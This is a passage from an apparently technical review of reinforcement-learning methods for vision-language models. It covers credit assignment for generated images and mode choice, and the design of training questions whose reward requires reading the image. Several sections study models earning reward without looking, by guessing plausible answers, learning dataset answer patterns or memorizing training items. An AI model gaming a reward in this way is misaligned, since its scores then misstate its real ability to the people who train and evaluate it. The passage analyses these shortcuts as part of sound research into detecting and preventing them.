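| Average | 41.2% | 45.8% | 24.2% | 25.5% |

The table doesn't establish Kim and colleagues' claim that the lower scores under joint credit prove "a spurious credit assignment". CV-Bench accounts for almost three quarters of LaViDa-O's gain, and without it the average gain falls from 4.6 to 1.5 points. LaViDa-O's CV-Bench score is also unstable, since another version with factorized credit, which regenerated only part of the picture, scored just 51.9%.

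The two versions differ in what the model can see during an update, as well as in how they assign credit. Each update masks some of the finished tokens again and trains the model on its predictions for them. Under joint credit, the model can see parts of the later text while it predicts image tokens, although that text did not exist when it generated the image. The factorized version removes this leak and also separates the rewards. Isolating the effect of credit would require a version that removes the leak but keeps the joint reward.

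Factorized credit isn't necessarily more accurate, either. If a drawing helps the model reach the right answer, the drawing should get some credit for that answer. The exact update that Kim and colleagues derive for the image includes a term for this credit, but their factorized version drops it. Dropping the term may reduce noise, but a helpful drawing that looks unlike the reference then gets little credit.

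### BRAID: shared credit plus a judge

*Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, BRAID, uses the answer's advantage to train both text and image generation. The text gets an ordinary GRPO update. The images have no token probabilities to raise or lower, because BAGEL, the 7-billion-parameter model that produces them, works by gradually removing noise. BRAID therefore converts the advantage into a number between 0 and 1. A high number moves the noise-removal process towards the image it produced, and a low number moves it away.

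A response can contain several images, and the final answer doesn't show which ones helped. BRAID therefore uses GPT-5.2 to rate each image on whether it carries out the intended operation, is free of invented content, helps with the answer and is unlikely to mislead. BRAID converts each rating into an advantage relative to the other images in the group, then adds it to that image's share of the answer's advantage.

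| Version | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| BAGEL | 59.46% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.99% |
| Reinforcement learning on text only | 62.10% |
| Text and images, answer reward only | 62.68% |
| Text and images, answer reward and judge | 65.19% |

Hu and colleagues find that the average falls by 3.09 points when the image generator is frozen and by 2.51 when the judge is removed. The first drop includes the judge's contribution, because the judge's reward applies only to images and has no effect on a frozen generator. Training the generator on the answer reward alone adds 0.58 points, and the judge adds another 2.51. Hu and colleagues conclude that training the generator matters more than the judge, but the shared advantage alone seems to teach the model little about which images help.

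One of their examples suggests why. All three versions trained with reinforcement learning answer a visual search question correctly, but the one without the judge draws invented details and the one with a frozen generator draws a distorted picture. Rewarding the correct answer would reinforce both pictures, just as it reinforces the misreading in response D.

These are differences between single reported runs, and an ordinary training setting had a larger effect. When training used all the new responses in one update instead of two, the average fell to 61.93%. One could also test an image by continuing from it several times, as tree methods do with text, but neither BRAID nor the discrete-diffusion study does this.

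### Crediting the choice to use a visual step

A model can also learn whether a visual step is worth taking. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose between reasoning in plain text and "grounded" reasoning, in which it writes the coordinates of boxes around the objects it mentions. The model doesn't generate images. The training algorithm, AdaGRPO, uses the first token to set the mode and makes the model answer each question equally often in both modes.

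The tokens after the first get the usual GRPO advantage. The first token's advantage is the estimated probability that a response in its mode beats one in the other mode,

$$A_{\text{grounded}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_g-\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_t^2}}\right),\qquad A_{\text{text}} = 1 - A_{\text{grounded}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards in each mode and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If three of four grounded responses are right and one of four text responses is, the advantages are 0.79 and 0.21. Both are positive, but the update still favours the better mode. Leaving clipping aside, it moves the probability of choosing the grounded mode towards 79%.

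The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% over eight benchmarks with AdaGRPO, 50.3% without the special advantage for the first token, and 49.6% with plain GRPO. It learned to divide the questions sensibly, choosing grounded reasoning for 99% of those on V\* and for at most 2% of those on the four mathematics benchmarks.

The model's freedom to choose a mode explains only part of its advantage over a single mode. On MathVision, it never chose grounded reasoning, yet it scored 24.5%, compared with 23.0% when the researchers forced it to use text. During testing, the model could switch modes and try again if it got stuck, which may have helped.

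Branch-conditional policy optimization (BCPO) applies a similar idea to generated video. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) use it in *RynnUnify* to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about physical scenes, such as what will happen if a robot moves an object. The model can answer directly or first request a predicted video from a generator that stays fixed during training. For each question where both paths are possible, the model writes four responses of each kind.

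BCPO in effect uses a tree with one fork at the start, and compares each response only with the others on the same path. If three of four responses with video are right, the right ones get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, as in the tree example after a correct reading. The difference between the two paths' average rewards sets a target for how often the model should request a video on that kind of question.

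The trained model scored 6.0 points higher than direct reasoning on the researchers' own benchmark, Rynn-GEU. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the videos and how much from further training.

Both methods credit the choice of path more than any particular token on it. BCPO assigns the same advantage to the request for a video and the reasoning that follows, so a good request can get a penalty because the model misinterpreted the video. The path with video also gives the model an extra turn to work out what matters in the question. Returning an irrelevant video to some requests would show how much of the benefit depends on the video's content.

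## Can tasks be built so that the reward requires looking?

Another approach is to keep GRPO as it is and change the questions so that a model can rarely earn the reward without reading the image. In the two-stage model, this lowers $g$, the chance of a right answer without a correct reading. Yao and colleagues did a mild version of this when they deleted from geometry questions any information the diagram already showed. In the second half of *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues build a whole training set on this idea.

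### An image that is needed and a task that is learnable

One approach sets two requirements for a training question. The model must need the image to answer correctly (visual necessity), and it must get the question right on some attempts and wrong on others (learnability). A question about a number plate too blurred for any model to read meets the first requirement but not the second, so the model learns nothing from it.

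To measure both, they had the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. If $b$ is the success rate with the image and $b_\varnothing$ the rate without, visual necessity is $b - b_\varnothing$, and a question counts as learnable if $0 < b < 1$. GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group before it can learn from correctness. With a success probability of $p$, a group of five contains both with probability

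$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5,$$

which is 94% at $p=0.5$, 76% at $p=0.25$ and 5% at $p=0.01$.

### Plots in which one fact changes

The training images are coordinate plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. A similar plot, held out for testing, comes with the question "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a twin of the plot, K8 is at (6, −1) instead. Everything else is the same, including the question, but the answer is now 6.

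Ye, Jiang and colleagues call this task "discovery" because the model must work out which point matters before it can read the coordinate. In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters the plot without affecting the answer. Each plot also comes with an identification question, which asks only for the point's label. The training set has 2,880 prompts, from 720 pairs of plots with two questions per plot. GRPO treats the questions about paired plots as unrelated, and correctness and format each count for half the reward.

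Without the images, the untrained model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 responses (0.3%). About 93% of the prompts met both requirements. The 0.3% understates how well a model could do without images, because the untrained model tends to answer 0, which is never a correct coordinate. There are 14 possible coordinates, so a model that always named one of them would get about 7% of the discovery questions right if all 14 were equally common.

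### What the model learned from the plots

The main test used 200 discovery questions about new plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had. The table shows averages over four runs with different random seeds (three for the captions) after 30 steps. All models saw real images during the test.

| Training | Discovery accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | |
| Real images | 74.6% | +32.1 |
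| Gray canvases | 39.2% | −3.3 |
| Real images with captions | 54.5% | +12.0 |

One run with real images continued to 100 steps and reached 87.5%, and another reached 89.5%. The first model also improved on easier questions it had never trained on. Its accuracy on the same plots rose from 62% to 95% when the question named the point, and from 61% to 89% when an arrow also marked it.

Training on gray canvases produced none of the gain, whereas on Geometry3K it had produced much of the gain. But the blind model had almost nothing to learn from, because 95% to 100% of its groups in the first training step contained no right answer. By step 30 of one run, it got about 6% of the discovery questions right during training, close to what guessing a possible coordinate would achieve. The control therefore confirms that the model can't earn much reward without the images, but it doesn't show what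 the model learned from them.

The version with captions gives better evidence on that point. The model saw the image plus a description that a larger model had written without knowing the question. From such captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the 8-point discovery questions and 44.5% of the 12-point ones. Training with captions earned as much reward as training without them, but the gain in discovery was nearly two thirds smaller. General practice with this kind of question and answer format can therefore explain at most about a third of the gain without captions. It probably explains less, because the captions didn't answer every question and the model still had to look at some of the plots.

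The reward was also a poor guide to progress. It passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, while accuracy on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75. Each step used 240 prompts, so by step 13 the model was on its second pass through the training set. Some of the high reward may therefore reflect memorization.

### Why one advantage per response is enough here

GRPO's uniform advantage works here because the reading is almost the only step that can go wrong. Once the model has found the point and read its coordinate, it only has to write the number down. In the two-stage model, $q$ is close to 1 and $g$ is at most about 0.07. With $p=0.7$ as before and a guessed value of 0.95 for $q$, whether the reading was right accounts for 75% of the variance in reward, compared with 34% in the earlier case with good reasoning and four answer options. The response's advantage therefore usually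 has the right sign for the reading too.

The advantage still doesn't show which token made the answer right or wrong. Suppose the model writes that K8 is the lowest point and that its x-coordinate is 1. It identified the point correctly and misread the coordinate, but both statements get the same penalty. If it picks K3 by mistake and K3 has the same x-coordinate as K8, training rewards the mistake. These cases match responses C and D in the chart example, except that both steps here are perception steps, rather than a reading and an addition.

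The identification questions help with this, since they reward finding the point separately from reading it. In three further runs, Ye, Jiang and colleagues kept the identification questions but replaced the discovery questions with questions that named the point. The models reached 69.5% to 72.0% on discovery questions without training on them, compared with 73.0% to 76.0% for the matching runs that trained on them. Splitting a task into questions that a program can check separately gives feedback on each step without changing the algorithm.

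Even when a question can't be answered without the image, a model can read the image correctly and then make a mistake in its reasoning. GRPO would therefore still penalize many correct readings on questions that also require a difficult calculation.

### The cost on ordinary questions

A model trained only on plots gets worse at other tasks. Ye, Jiang and colleagues mixed the plot questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K in four proportions and trained one model on each mixture for 30 steps. They measured discovery on a separate set of 20-point plots.

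| Share of plot questions | Change in discovery, points | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

With plots alone, accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 53.2% on MathVista and from 53.6% to 45.7% on BLINK. On ViRL39K, the drop was mostly in the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%, not far above the 27% expected from guessing. The plot questions never include answer options, so the model may have become worse at choosing among options without becoming worse at seeing. Asking the same questions without options would test this.

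A mixture with one third plot questions kept more than 80% of the discovery gain and matched the untrained model on all three ordinary tests. But it lost most of the gain from ordinary training. It gained 1.0 point on ViRL39K, compared with 3.9 for training on ordinary questions alone, even though two thirds of its questions were ordinary. These are single runs, so small differences between the mixtures mean little.

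### Filtering existing questions

Another approach is to remove existing questions that a model can answer without looking. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, did this for Video-R1-260K, which has 263,071 questions about videos and images. They gave GPT-5-mini only the text of each question and discarded the 30.9% that it answered correctly. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the rest with GRPO and called the result VidGround. The scores are averages over three video benchmarks, with different numbers of frames shown to the model.

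| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Supervised training only | 50.9% | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Video-R1, all questions | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| VidGround, filtered questions | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The headline gain of 6.2 points is the difference between the last two rows at 64 frames. Video-R1 scores below the original model, so VidGround improves on its own starting point by only 2.2 to 2.4 points.

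The filter may not explain the 6.2 points either. Video-R1 goes through supervised training before reinforcement learning, and the supervised model in the table also scores below the original. If that model is Video-R1's starting point, reinforcement learning on all the questions raised the score at 16 and 32 frames, and the supervised stage caused the loss. A fair comparison would train the original model with the same algorithm on all the questions, or on a random 69% of them.

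The filter is also imprecise. GPT-5-mini answered each question once, and guessing would get a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so some of the discarded questions did need the video. Keeping the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong also favours hard ones, so the remaining set differs in difficulty as well as in visual need. A stricter filter, based on three models, kept 56.2% of the questions and scored lower than VidGround (55.7% at 16 frames), while a slightly looser version that kept 61.1% scored 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overly strict filtering removes too much variety.

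### Questions that need several looks

*HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates new questions about real images in which each step depends on an earlier one. One example uses an infographic about book censorship. The model has to count the letters after the slash in a web address (6), find the chart slice labelled 6%, note its colour (red), and check that a drawing of a book has the same colour. It then finds the percentage beside the red building (16), adds the one for databases (18) to get 34, finds the slice with the closest value (32), and subtracts the original 6 to get 26.

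A large Qwen model writes the questions after another program has outlined the objects in the image. Four people then solve each question independently, and the researchers keep it only if all four get the same number. They also remove questions that a weaker model answers correctly in all eight attempts. They don't describe testing whether a model can answer without the image, so the need to look is a design goal they haven't shown to be met. In the censorship example, the question states that the answer is 0 if the colours don't match, which makes 0 an attractive guess for a model that hasn't looked.

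When a task requires a long chain of steps, a right answer is better evidence that the model read the image correctly, because a mistake at any step usually changes the final number. But a wrong answer is harder to trace to a particular step, and GRPO penalizes the correct readings along with the one mistake, as in the earlier example of an answer that depends on seven details.

The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on mathematics questions alone and on mathematics questions plus 6,000 to 8,000 of the new questions. Adding the new questions raised each model's score on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The average gain over all 24 was about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Scores also improved on videos, although the new questions used only still images. On MMStar, where earlier tests showed that a model without the image does no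 better than chance, the smaller model gained 0.1 points and the larger lost 1.1. The comparison also has no run with the same number of ordinary image questions, so the benefit could come from adding varied images to the mathematics training.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the chains matter by shortening the questions. On five benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 70.4% with full chains, 66.7% with the second half of each chain and 64.3% with only the last step. But in their main results, the model without any of the new questions averaged 68.5% on the same benchmarks, so adding shortened questions was apparently worse than adding none. Shorter length alone would not explain this. The last step of the censorship question refers to "this calculated sum", so some shortened questions may have been hard to understand.

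### The same image with different wording

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* keeps the images fixed and changes how much the question reveals. For each of 540 images from existing benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions, three with the help of the original question or smaller questions about the image, and one from the image alone. Without the images, six open models got only 1% to 9% right.

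The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with GRPO, separately on each set of questions, using 440 of the images. Accuracy on questions about the other 100 images rose by 17 to 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. Training on original questions rewritten to be harder and more dependent on the image gave the best result. Training on the questions written from the image alone, which give away the least, did not transfer as well. Those questions also had the least reliable answers, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of them, compared with 21.9% of the rewritten ones.

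The gains don't establish the researchers' conclusion that training reduced the model's reliance on text. Models could barely answer these questions from text alone, so there was little reliance to reduce. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. This could also affect the results on other sources, which they treat as free of the problem, because a model that has learned to state its answer clearly would do so on new questions too. It would help to compare the model with one trained on the original questions about the same images, and with another trained on the new questions without images.

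### Why blind gains survive a filter

Filtering may not be enough, as blind training shows. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang and colleagues found that models improved even when the training images were black, although GPT-5-mini had selected the questions as needing their images.

Xiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what a single question requires from what a whole dataset makes learnable. Suppose 100 geometry questions each need their diagram, but the answer to 30 of them is 60 degrees. No one could work out the answer to a single question without its diagram, but a model trained on all 100 can learn to answer 60 degrees every time and earn the reward on 30 of them. A filter that checks one question at a time won't detect this pattern, and it can only remove questions that the filtering model can already answer. Similar patterns may also exist in the answer options or in standard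 types of problem.

Paired images limit such patterns because, when the same question has different answers for two images, a fixed text-only answer can be right for at most one of them. Pairing alone would still allow 50% accuracy without the images, but blind accuracy is much lower on the coordinate plots because their answers are spread over many values. Even there, the blind model learned to name a coordinate that could occur. An audit of the untrained model would miss such a pattern, but a short blind training run can reveal it.

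Blind gains on filtered data can come from general practice in solving problems as well as from such patterns. The question about the lowest point offers almost nothing to practise without the plot, so it is a clean test of whether a model learns to look, but the model learns little reasoning from it. In a dataset meant to teach both looking and reasoning, some blind gain may be unavoidable and even desirable.

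### From plots to photographs

A program that draws a plot stores every coordinate, so it can move one point and compute the new answer exactly. A photograph has no such record, and its contents are easier to guess. One question in Video-R1-260K asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, and a model can answer "a rope" without using the video.

Editing photographs into pairs could break these associations, but the edits might leave traces that a model learns to use. Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested even their drawn plots for such traces, by checking whether simple classifiers could tell the twins apart. Two of the six sets of plots narrowly failed the test, but the 20-point set used for the main result passed. HopChain avoids editing by having four annotators verify the answer to each question, but it can't use images in which the program finds no objects to outline.

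Other tasks alter the input in a known way, so the answer can be checked. Ye, Jiang and colleagues cite ViCrit, which inserts a small error into a human-written caption and rewards the model for finding it, and Visual Jigsaw, which shuffles pieces of an image and rewards the model for giving the correct order. Both report gains on benchmarks, but Ye, Jiang and colleagues say neither includes a blind-training control.

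It is not yet clear how far the skill learned from plots extends. On an older set of coordinate plots, the share of pairs answered correctly rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On plots in a different format, which mark the location of the value to read, the gain was only 3.3 points in one run and 5.3 in another. The model trained on the mixture with one third plot questions scored 1.1 points above the untrained model on BLINK, which includes photographs, but with 1,901 questions a difference that small could be due to chance. Training on a second constructed set, of 3,000 pairs, improved the model's reading of marked values by 15 to 23 points but not its ability to find a named point. A model trained on a task that requires the image may therefore learn only the kind of looking that the task requires.
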